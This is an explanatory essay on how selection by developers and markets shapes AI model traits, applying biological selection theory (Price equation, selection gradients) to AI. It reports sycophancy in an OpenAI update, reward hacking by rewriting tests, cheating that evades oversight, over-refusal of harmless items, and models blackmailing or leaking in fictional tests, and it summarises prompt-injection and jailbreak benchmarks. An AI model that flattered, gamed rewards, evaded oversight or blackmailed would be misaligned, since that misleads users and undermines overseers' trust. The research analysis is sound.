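# How selection by developers and markets shapes the behaviour of AI models

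## What does it mean to say that AI models are selected?

Selection is any process that makes some models, versions or behaviours more common than others because of how they perform. An AI model goes through several such processes between its first training run and its daily use, and in most of them people accept or reject the model as a whole. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had many candidate updates of its model GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that staff narrowed these to the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, then tested those on some users. Users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH, including its tendency to flatter users lavishly. When one user asked, as a joke, about opening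 a "soggy cereal cafe", it said the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

### The basic terms

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes what is likely to come next. It writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the first phase of training, pre-training, as practice in predicting how books, news articles, code and forum conversations continue. This phase produces a base model. Good prediction takes more than grammar. For example, continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires some ability to do arithmetic.

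A base model only continues text, so developers train it further. Fine-tuning is additional training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of the April episode, its staff first fine-tune the model on ideal answers written by humans or existing models, then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and how much each one counts shapes the resulting model. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint.

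Some of a model's behaviour comes from outside its weights, for example from the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) records that the system prompt for ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" personality described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor".

Developers compare versions using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark can measure a capability, such as mathematics, or a trait, which is any measurable tendency in a model's behaviour. One trait is refusal, which means declining a request. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal. Another trait is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. A third is reward hacking, which means earning a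 reward without doing the task it was meant to reward, as when a coding model rewarded for passing tests rewrites the tests.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The term "selection" can be used loosely outside biology, so a test is useful. The standard one comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, whose paper *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, none of which mentions genes. Individuals differ from one another (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

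Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies these conditions to AI and interprets heredity broadly, requiring only that later versions resemble earlier ones, whether through copying, redesign or imitation. Hendrycks also argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems, a conclusion that other researchers dispute. The conditions alone are not enough to establish it. A population that meets them will tend to change, but the direction and speed depend on what is doing the selecting. The four stages at which selection acts on AI models also differ considerably in how fully they meet the conditions.

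### Four stages of selection

The earliest stage of selection is the training run. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) treat each pairing of a prompt with a possible answer as a member of a population. Each training update changes how often the pairs occur. Variation comes from the many answers a model can give to one prompt, and the reward determines which of them become more common. Heredity is perfect in one respect, because a sycophantic answer is equally sycophantic whichever checkpoint produced it. They show that training, described this way, obeys the Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology for changes in a trait's average. They also built a toy system of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. If no answer displays a trait, the trait can neither rise nor fall, however closely it goes with reward. In this picture, reinforcement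 learning is therefore limited to amplifying what a model already does at least occasionally.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, instead treats the population as computations inside the network, which gain or lose influence according to the behaviour they lead to. For example, if a circuit makes grabbing more likely when trash is near, and grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens that circuit. Answers are far easier to count than circuits, and they are enough to describe what a training run did on a known set of prompts. Circuits matter for predicting how the model will respond to prompts that nobody scored, because the circuits that training strengthened will influence those responses too.

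The developer then chooses among versions of the model. Versions differ because staff change the data, the reward signals and their weighting. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then merges them into a single model. Staff choose which complete set of weights to keep based on benchmarks, safety tests, hands-on trials by experts, and A/B tests, which give different groups of users different versions and compare their reactions.

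A new version of a model inherits a lot from the previous one when the developer continues training the same weights. It inherits less when the developer trains from scratch, but much still carries over through data and methods. For example, OpenAI discovered that a reward meant for the Nerdy personality had been favouring metaphors about goblins and other creatures. Its staff later found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality.

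Developers choosing which model to release must also take its good and bad traits together. When OpenAI dropped HH, it went back to GG, its version from late March. GG was also too sycophantic, as chief executive Sam Altman admitted of the recent updates, but it had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains that philosophers of biology use the term "interactor" for something that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, with the result that some kinds get copied more than others. In a release decision, the interactor is the entire model, including both its flattery and its coding skill.

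Millions of people and firms then adopt some products and abandon others for their own reasons. The products vary in price and speed as well as behaviour. Fitness, a model's contribution to the next round, can here mean market share or hours of use. This stage clearly has variation and differential propagation. Heredity is weaker, because a customer who switches chatbots has not created a new model. Customers' preferences reach the next generation only if developers look at the usage figures and build accordingly.

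Developers pay attention to how widely their models are used. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told OpenAI's staff that the new and safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and pointed them to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Adoption meets Lewontin's test when developers respond to it in this way. Otherwise, it only changes the shares of models that already exist.

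Finally, other people copy what works. A company can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, train its own model on another model's answers, or borrow a system prompt. The copier chooses the original and usually alters it, which adds variation. Copied weights keep all of the model's habits, at least until further training changes them. Training on a model's answers passes on what shows up in the text, and a borrowed prompt passes on only its instructions. Hendrycks adds that even a model trained from scratch may inherit the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked for earlier ones. The support for this is mostly analogy, such as Microsoft replacing its Internet Explorer browser with Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

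In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which all three conditions hold. They ran populations of twenty AI agents for 25 rounds of arithmetic problems. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. When one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with an agent whose prompt was a reworded copy of one used by one of the five most profitable survivors.

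In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other market charged one unit per token and ignored mistakes. An agent that wrote the initial average of 309 tokens per problem would have gone bankrupt in its fifth round. By the last round the average was down to 160 tokens, accuracy had fallen to 10%, and the prompts included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs of this market, every surviving agent descended from a single founding prompt. No agent knew the rules of its market, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so strategy cannot explain the result.

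Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which they removed agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant, but it is large enough to suggest that rewording might shift a trait without selection. The researchers also built heredity into the experiment themselves, so it shows that markets can select among prompts in this way, but not how often real markets do.

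### Reweighting answers and reweighting models

Gradient training, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights in small steps to improve its score, changes how likely that model is to give each answer. A market acts on whole models by changing how much each one is used. If half of a chatbot's users leave for a rival, both models behave exactly as they did before, but the average answer that people receive has changed.

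The practical difference between training and customer choice is how precisely they can select traits. A reward can in principle penalise flattery without affecting coding, while a customer who wants HH's coding has to accept its manners too. In practice training is less precise, because all of a model's answers come from the same weights. OpenAI applied the reward that favoured goblins only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. The growth of a single organism is arguably a better biological comparison for a training run. Treating the answers as a population is still useful for tracking averages, as long as they aren't assumed to be independent organisms.

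### Selection of a trait and selection for a trait

HH beat its rivals and flattered people, but it does not follow that it won by flattery. The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection of a trait from selection for it, a distinction he restates briefly in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is selection of a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, and selection for a trait when having it causes them to do better. Suppose a sieve has only round holes, and in a batch of marbles all the round ones are red and all the square ones are some other colour. Only red marbles get through. There is selection of redness but selection for roundness, because a green round marble would also have gone through.

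The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected to Sober's distinction. They argued that natural selection, being mindless, cannot favour only one of two traits that always occur together. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies with the example of the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Both traits spread together, but only pumping keeps an animal alive. An experimenter could confirm this by muffling the noise in some animals and stopping the pumping in others. The reply seems right, because causes do not need a mind behind them, and an experiment can separate traits that always occur together in a given population.

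The token market is a clear AI example because the researchers wrote the payment rule themselves. The rule charged agents for tokens but not for mistakes, so there was selection for brevity. There was also selection of inaccuracy, because agents that wrote out less working got fewer answers right (across all agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82). The market would not have penalised a prompt that made the model both brief and correct.

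HH is harder to classify. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so an A/B test between whole models cannot isolate the difference users were responding to. OpenAI concluded that a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, since such feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. If so, there was selection for sycophancy during training, and perhaps again in the A/B test, even if nobody at the company wanted it. In Sober's usage, "selection for" a trait means that the trait caused the selection, and an intention to select it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

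Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker when training strengthens or weakens it even though the reward does not explicitly target it. For example, a reward based on thumbs-up ratings does not explicitly target flattery, but flattery may well earn those ratings. Sycophancy that developed this way would be a hitchhiker, but training would also be selecting for it.

Soubki and colleagues' own example shows how easy it is to confuse the two ideas. They present the tail of the male long-tailed widowbird, whose feathers grow to about half a metre, as a trait that goes along with fitness without causing it. Yet in the 1982 experiment they cite, the biologist Malte Andersson glued extra feathers onto some males, and those males mated more successfully. That looks like evidence of selection for long tails, at least if fitness is measured by mating success.

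The distinction affects what a developer should do about an unwanted trait. If HH's flattery only came with another improvement that users liked, OpenAI could separate the two, and the next version selected would not flatter. If users liked the flattery itself, it will tend to return whenever similar users choose between versions. To find out which explanation is right, a developer needs to compare two versions that differ in flattery and in as little else as possible. Developers can make this kind of comparison more easily than ornithologists can, because they can copy a model exactly and alter one of the copies, although further training against one habit may change others.

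## How is a trait's link to selection measured?

The average behaviour of the AI models in use can change because some models gain users at the expense of others, or because the models themselves change. If chatbots give blunter answers this year than last, people may have moved to blunter products, or the same products may have become blunter. Biologists face the same ambiguity when a population changes, and many of their methods for resolving it are related to an equation that George Price published in *Selection and Covariance* (1970).

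### The Price equation

The equation follows from the definition of an average. The steps here use the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*. Number the models on a market and call any one of them model i. Let qᵢ stand for its share of all use and zᵢ for its score on some trait, such as caution. The average score across the market is

z̄ = Σqᵢzᵢ

where Σ means adding up over all the models. After a round of selection, qᵢ′ is the share that model i or its successors hold, and zᵢ′ is their score, so the new average is Σqᵢ′zᵢ′. Write zᵢ′ as the old score plus a change, zᵢ + Δzᵢ. Subtracting the old average from the new one then gives

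Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′Δzᵢ

Now define fitness as the factor by which a share grows, wᵢ = qᵢ′/qᵢ. A model that goes from 10% of the market to 12% has a fitness of 1.2. Shares always add up to one, so average fitness is exactly 1 when each model counts in proportion to its old share. Replacing qᵢ′ with qᵢwᵢ turns the sum of share changes into the average of w × z minus the average of z. Because w averages 1, this is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when high-scoring models tend to gain share and negative when they tend to lose it. The result is the Price equation:

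Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here E means an average weighted by the old shares. Cov(w, z) is the selection term, and E(wΔz) is the transmission term.

Suppose two models each hold half the market, and they score 0.9 and 0.5 for caution, for an average of 0.70. Over a year the cautious model's share falls to 40% and its rival's rises to 60%, so their fitnesses are 0.8 and 1.2. If neither model had changed, the average would now be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66, so the selection term is −0.04. Both makers also retrained their models, which raised the scores to 0.95 and 0.60. Weighted by the new shares, these increases add 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.08, and the average ends at 0.74. Customers moved away from the more cautious model, but anyone who looked only at the average would think they had come to prefer caution.

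The transmission term covers everything except changes in share. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, includes even lightning strikes. For AI models, it would include retraining, a new system prompt or a different safety filter. The term is sometimes zero, as in Price's example of students taking a course. If students with higher IQs are more likely to pass, and the course does not change anyone's IQ, selection alone explains why those who pass have a higher average IQ than those who enrolled. The term is also zero for a training run if the population consists of answers, because an answer's score does not change.

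Frank also points out that qᵢ′ records descent. If a cautious model's successor is reckless, the successor's users still count towards the cautious ancestor, and the lost caution appears in the transmission term. A descendant with several ancestors counts partly towards each. This is convenient for AI, where developers merge models and train them on each other's answers, although someone has to decide what fraction to assign to each ancestor.

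A trait's average can stay stable while large changes cancel out. In *Is information a selectable trait?*, Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014) ran populations of 400 self-copying computer programs and tracked each program's ancestry, which let them measure the effects of selection and copying errors directly. Selection strongly favoured programs whose code held more information about their environment, while copying errors tend to destroy such information. When the two effects balance, the average stops changing even though selection remains just as strong. Similarly, the average caution of models in a market could stay stable if customers kept leaving cautious models while developers kept making their models more cautious.

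Some theorists consider the equation empty because it is true by definition. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that you have to score one more goal than your opponent. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. The critics are right that the equation cannot forecast, since, as Frank acknowledges, it does not contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds of selection. This matters less for measurement, because a researcher who has the shares, scores and ancestry of all models at two dates can calculate both terms without a theory of why customers switched models.

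According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price wrote to the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that his equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population. The covariance is the slope of the straight line that best relates fitness to the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance (the average squared distance from its mean). In the example, the slope is −1 and the variance is 0.04. If both models had scored 0.7, the variance, and therefore the selection term, would have been zero however strongly customers felt about caution.

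### The breeder's equation

The Price equation describes a round of selection that is already over. Animal and plant breeders want to know in advance what they will get if they breed only from certain individuals, and for this they use the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the change in a trait's average caused by selection within one generation. The response, R, is the change in the average between that generation and the next. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's total variance that comes from genes with additive effects. Suppose a farmer breeds from sheep that are on average 10 kg heavier than the flock. If the heritability is 0.3, their lambs should grow up to be on average 3 kg heavier than the previous generation.

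For AI models, S would be the shift in average caution after customers switch models or a developer discards some versions, and R would be the shift between one generation of models and the next. Heritability would be the fraction of a difference between models that carries over to their successors. It would be close to 1 for exact copies and lower for models that developers train from scratch.

The breeder's equation has no term for developers deliberately pushing a trait in one direction. In the two-model market, S was −0.04, but average caution rose by 0.04. To fit the equation, heritability would have to be −1, which is impossible because a ratio of variances can't be negative. The equation suits AI models only where developers leave the trait alone or the analyst adds their changes separately.

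### Several traits at once

Customers choose whole models, so the differential for caution also reflects every other trait that tends to come with caution. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, showed how to separate these effects. They were partly answering Lewontin and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who had accused biologists of breaking organisms into traits and inventing a story about the usefulness of each. Lande and Arnold's alternative was to measure selection on several traits together, using two equations:

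S = Pβ

response = Gβ

In these equations, S and β are lists with one number per trait, and P and G are square tables of numbers (matrices). With a single trait, the equations reduce to the breeder's equation, because β is then S/P and h² is G/P.

| Symbol | In biology | For AI models |
|---|---|---|
| S, the selection differentials | Change in each trait's average within a generation, whatever the cause | Change in average capability, caution and so on after users switch or developers discard versions, before anyone retrains |
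| P | Variance of each trait and covariance of each pair | How much models differ in each trait, and which traits tend to occur together |
| β, the selection gradients | Effect of each trait on relative fitness with the other measured traits held constant | Effect of a little more caution on market share, between models that are equal in the other measured traits |
| G | The part of P that comes from additive genetic effects | The part of P that successors inherit through weights, data and methods |
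| Response | Change in each trait's average from one generation to the next | Change in each trait's average between one generation of models and the next |

Suppose researchers have standardised capability and caution, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 1. The two traits have a correlation of −0.4, meaning that more capable models tend to be less cautious. Customers like both traits. The gradient is 0.5 for capability and 0.1 for caution, so a model one standard deviation more cautious than an equally capable rival has a relative fitness 0.1 higher. The differentials are

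capability: 0.5 + (−0.4 × 0.1) = 0.46

caution: (−0.4 × 0.5) + 0.1 = −0.10

Average caution falls by a tenth of a standard deviation even though buyers favour it, because they favour capability more and the more capable models on offer tend to be less cautious. Average caution would not change if its selection gradient were 0.2, or if its correlation with capability were −0.2.

The response in the next generation depends on why the traits are correlated. Suppose successors inherit half the variance in each trait. If they also inherit half the covariance, the responses are 0.23 for capability and −0.05 for caution. But if the correlation comes entirely from system prompts that developers rewrite for every version, successors inherit none of the covariance. The response for caution is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the next generation is slightly more cautious. The same customer choices can therefore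 raise or lower caution, depending on G.

A differential and a gradient can have opposite signs in real data too. Lande and Arnold analysed 94 shield bugs that Arnold had collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, of which 39 were alive (figures from Holsinger's 2017 lecture notes, *Selection on multiple characters*). The differential for thorax size was −0.06, so survivors had, if anything, slightly smaller thoraxes than the bugs as a whole. Yet the gradient was 0.58, so among bugs with the same other measurements, those with larger thoraxes survived more often. Long wings were a serious disadvantage, with a gradient of −0.74, and bugs with large thoraxes tended to have long wings (the correlation was 0.71). This correlation contributed 0.71 × −0.74, or about −0.53, to the thorax differential, which cancelled most of the benefit of a large thorax.

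Estimating G takes more work, because it requires data on parents and offspring. Arnold estimated it for the number of vertebrae in Californian garter snakes, using about 1,000 offspring of 100 mothers. Inland snakes had about 16 more body vertebrae and 10 more tail vertebrae than coastal ones. Holsinger calculates that 51% of the difference in tail vertebrae came from selection on the tail itself and 49% from selection on the body. The calculation assumes that G stayed constant and that selection, rather than chance, separated the populations. A comparable study of AI would need traits measured the same way in many models and their successors.

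### Correlated responses and Belyaev's foxes

Biologists call a change in one trait caused by selection on another a correlated response. Pilgrim and colleagues produced one in their token market, where agents lost accuracy although only tokens cost them money. Token use and accuracy also had a correlation of 0.78 when agents were removed at random, so the link came from how the model does arithmetic rather than from the market. The evidence that selection for accuracy raises token use is weaker. Average token use rose from 312 to 443 in the market that punished mistakes, but it also rose to 383 under random removal, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

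The best-known biological example is an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. His team bred only from the tamest foxes, about 5% of males and 20% of females in each generation, according to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*. In the usual telling, ten generations of selection turned wild foxes into animals that craved human attention. They also developed floppy ears, curled tails, patches of white fur and a longer breeding season, though nobody had selected for these. Charles Darwin had noticed similar traits across domestic animals, and researchers later named the set "domestication syndrome". Belyaev proposed that selection on behaviour had disturbed the regulation of several connected systems in the body.

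*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) disputes much of this account. The foxes descended from animals that farmers on Prince Edward Island in Canada had bred since the late 19th century, so they were not wild. A photograph from 1922 shows a fur promoter there holding a fox in his arms. White patches, floppy ears and changes in the breeding season had all appeared on the Canadian farms before Belyaev began. Lord and colleagues also found that most of the traits were uncommon even among the tame foxes. White patches occurred in 12% of tame foxes and 1% of unselected foxes, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. Ears that stayed floppy for longer than usual occurred in 0.23% and 0.17%.

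In *Straw Foxes*, Zeder (2020) defended the fox experiment. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* summarises Zeder's reply as saying that signs of the syndrome in the founding foxes cannot logically refute its existence. In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, Wright and colleagues (2020) defend a smaller core of shared traits, but agree that there is little evidence that single genes with several effects cause the syndrome. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson respond that nobody has yet tested the syndrome rigorously.

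The foxes' Canadian origin doesn't rule out a correlated response, because an old trait becoming more common can count as one, and a rise from 1% to 12% would qualify. But chance can cause large differences between two small populations, even though Belyaev's successors periodically brought in foxes from other farms to limit this. Lord and colleagues also found no data on whether tamer foxes within the selected population were more likely to have white patches or curled tails. P measures that association, and without it the foxes are a plausible but unproven example of a correlated response. The evidence for selection's effect on tameness itself is stronger, since Belyaev selected for it.

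### Estimating gradients by regression

Researchers estimate gradients with multiple regression, a statistical method that finds the best-fitting values of α and β in an equation such as

w = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + ε

where w is relative fitness, z₁ and z₂ are the traits, α is a constant and ε is whatever the traits fail to explain. For AI models, each row of data could be a model, with its growth in market share as w and its standardised test scores as the traits. The same approach works for users' votes between answers. Lande and Arnold also included squared terms, because the best value may lie in the middle. Customers might dislike both a model that refuses too much and one that refuses too little, and a straight line through such data could be flat even if caution mattered to them a great deal.

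A regression can adjust only for traits the researcher has measured. If the researcher in the earlier example had no data on capability, the regression would give caution a gradient of −0.10 instead of 0.10, and the developer might conclude that customers dislike caution. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) describe a trade-off. Researchers can predict the response to selection from the genetic covariance between a trait and fitness, but then they cannot separate direct selection on the trait from selection on traits correlated with it. Gradients can separate the two, but only among the traits in the analysis.

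Adding more traits can make the estimates unreliable, as Mitchell-Olds and Shaw (1987) discuss in *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection*. If two traits nearly always occur together, the data contain few cases in which one varies without the other, so their effects are hard to separate. With two traits, the standard error of each gradient (its typical margin of error) grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²), where r is their correlation. A correlation of −0.4 increases the error by only 9%. At 0.82, the correlation between accuracy and token use in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, the error grows by about 75%, and at 0.95 it more than triples. Dropping one trait makes the estimate for the other look more precise, but that estimate then includes the effects of both.

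Small samples make these problems worse. With 94 bugs, the standard errors of the gradients were between 0.15 and 0.19, so a gradient of 0.1 would have been indistinguishable from zero. Random error also inflates the average estimate of selection's strength, because it pushes estimates away from zero in both directions. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) reports that one large survey of published gradients found an average strength of 0.16, while a later analysis suggested the true figure could be as low as 0.05 after allowing for sampling error.

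AI researchers may have even less data than it appears, because related models resemble each other. Ten versions of one chatbot are not ten independent observations. Pilgrim and colleagues dealt with this by treating each run of their experiment as a single data point, which reduced their sample from 1,751 agents to 30 runs.

Even a precise gradient may not reflect a causal effect. Svensson gives the example that birds in good condition may grow longer tails and also attract more mates for reasons unrelated to their tails. Similarly, a wealthy AI developer could afford both careful safety training and a large sales force, so its models would be cautious and popular even if caution attracted no customers. Including the developer's budget in the regression would help, if the figures were available. Fitness can also affect the trait. For example, a popular model may receive more complaints about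 refusals, and its developer may then retrain it to refuse less.

Standard regression also assumes that each trait affects fitness directly, when one may act through another. Suppose longer answers seem more helpful and users choose whatever seems most helpful. A regression that includes both length and perceived helpfulness will give length a gradient near zero, yet making the answers longer would still attract users. The gradient correctly measures the direct effect of length, but a developer deciding how long answers should be needs the total effect.

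### Changing one trait alone

Svensson notes that Mitchell-Olds and Shaw recommended treating any gradient as a provisional hypothesis until an experiment confirms it. In the study that serves as the model for such experiments, Andersson trimmed the tails of some male widowbirds and glued the feathers onto others. Tail length therefore no longer depended on a bird's health, so good condition cannot explain why the males with lengthened tails mated more. Soubki and colleagues add that males with shortened tails held their territories for as long as those with lengthened tails. This suggests that long tails increased mating by attracting females rather than by helping males keep territory.

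For a developer, the equivalent is an A/B test that randomly assigns users to two copies of a model, one of them trained to be more cautious. Users' wealth, the developer's reputation and the price would then be the same on average for both groups. The developer should still test both copies for capability, tone and length of answers before attributing any difference to caution. It would also help to give the other copy an equal amount of training on unrelated material, in case retraining itself affects users' reactions.

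If the customers in the earlier example took part in the experiment, the more cautious copy would do better, in line with caution's gradient of 0.1. A comparison of products already on the market would show cautious models losing market share. Both findings would be correct, because the experiment measures the effect of caution when everything else about the model is the same, while the market comparison measures what happens to caution when customers choose among existing models.

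An experiment's result also depends on who takes part. Svensson illustrates this with hypothetical voles, for which predation favours small bodies and crowding favours large ones, so the effect of size differs from place to place. Caution might similarly attract hospitals but put off novelists. Some biologists therefore vary the trait and the environment in the same experiment. A developer could do so by testing both copies on several groups of users, which would give a gradient for each group. To predict how average caution will change, the developer would still need to know which other traits cautious models tend to have, and would have to measure many models on the same tests to find out.

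## Do capability, helpfulness and safe behaviour rise and fall together?

Selecting models for capability also changes the traits that tend to accompany it, so whether this makes the models in use safer depends on how capability and safe behaviour are correlated. Researchers have looked for such correlations by comparing many finished models, and by training a model for one trait and checking what else changed. The results do not always agree.

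### Capability and safety across models

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) brought this question to prominence by comparing safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models. Many safety scores rose with capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, hence the title. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) gives the example of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answers. A model that knows more will make fewer false statements on such a test, even if its training did not make it more honest.

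Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. They ran up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024–25, on four safety benchmarks:

- R-Judge asks a model to read records of what agents did and label each one safe or unsafe.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads.
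- AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.
- AgentDojo also tests resistance to hidden instructions, but only five models have scores on it.

They measured capability by averaging each model's results on two exams, MMLU and GPQA. They report rank correlations, which are +1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated.

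Across 18 models, how well they did on AgentHarm had almost no correlation (+0.02) with how well they recognised harmless records in R-Judge. With only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about as often as two unrelated rankings would. The +0.02 isn't very secure either, since leaving out one developer at a time moved it to anywhere between −0.22 and +0.39.

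Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but the worst record on R-Judge's harmless cases, labelling 96% of them unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model may score well partly because it can't complete the tasks.

The measured correlation between capability and safety also depends on the scoring formula. R-Judge's official score correlated with MMLU at +0.76, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless correlated at only +0.16. The official score gives so little credit for recognising harmless records that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

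Wang and colleagues then compared capability with behaviour outside the four benchmarks. More capable models tended to succeed more often at simulated customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60), but they tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). In those scenarios, Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%.

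The correlation of −0.44 came from 21 models. It weakened to −0.16 after the researchers added 19 more, and was +0.07 among the new models alone. The 95% intervals for the original group, the enlarged group and the change between them all include zero, so the data don't establish that more capable models blackmail more, or that the relationship has changed. The evidence is stronger that capability predicted task success and good conduct differently. Across the 20 models with both results, the two correlations differed by 1.00, with an interval of 0.49 to 1.48, and the gap remained large whichever developer the researchers left out. They did not repeat the customer-service test on the new models.

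### Differences between developers

The correlation between capability and safety across all models can differ from the correlation within each company, and can have the opposite sign. Suppose one company's two models score 1 and 2 for capability and 8 and 9 for safety, while another's score 6 and 7 for capability and 2 and 3 for safety. Within each company the more capable model is safer, but across all four the more capable models tend to be less safe. This can easily happen with AI because a company's safety policies, data and reward signals affect all its models, while those models may differ mainly in size and age.

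Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between capability and each of two kinds of safe behaviour, separately for the models of six developers. The first column of correlations is for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

| Developer | Capability and resisting jailbreaks | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
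| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |

The averages, weighted by the number of models, are +0.26 for jailbreaks and −0.14 for blackmail and leaks, but they describe none of the six developers well. The figures for individual developers are also very uncertain. Mistral's four models, for example, are in exactly reverse order, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

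Models with similar exam results could behave very differently. Among three models with high and roughly equal capability, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. After adjusting for capability and for the small size of the groups, differences between developers accounted for about 34% of the variation in models' rankings on blackmail and leaks, and 57% on jailbreaks. This does not prove that company policy caused the differences, since two exams do not measure everything a model can do.

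Other tests also show differences between developers. In a study published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in October 2025, researchers asked models from four companies more than 300,000 questions about conflicts between values, and each model had its own pattern of priorities. But a developer's models can change a lot from one version to the next. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and o4-mini cheated on more than half of the tasks where cheating required causing serious harm and evading oversight, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 cheated on fewer than 10%.

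The relevant correlation therefore depends on who is choosing. Customers who switch companies also switch safety policies, so the correlation across the market matters for them, while a developer choosing among its own model versions should look at the correlation among those versions. If the estimates for OpenAI and Mistral were accurate, choosing the most capable version would tend to reduce blackmail by OpenAI's models and increase it by Mistral's.

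### Is safe behaviour one trait or many?

Safe behaviour seems to be less of a single trait than capability is, so a model's result on one safety test may not predict its results on others, and a single correlation with capability may not cover them all. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Benchmarks of the same capability gave consistently similar rankings, but benchmarks of the same safety concept did not. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) similarly reports that, among nine safety tests from Ren and colleagues' data, many were barely correlated, although three jailbreak tests clearly correlated with each other.

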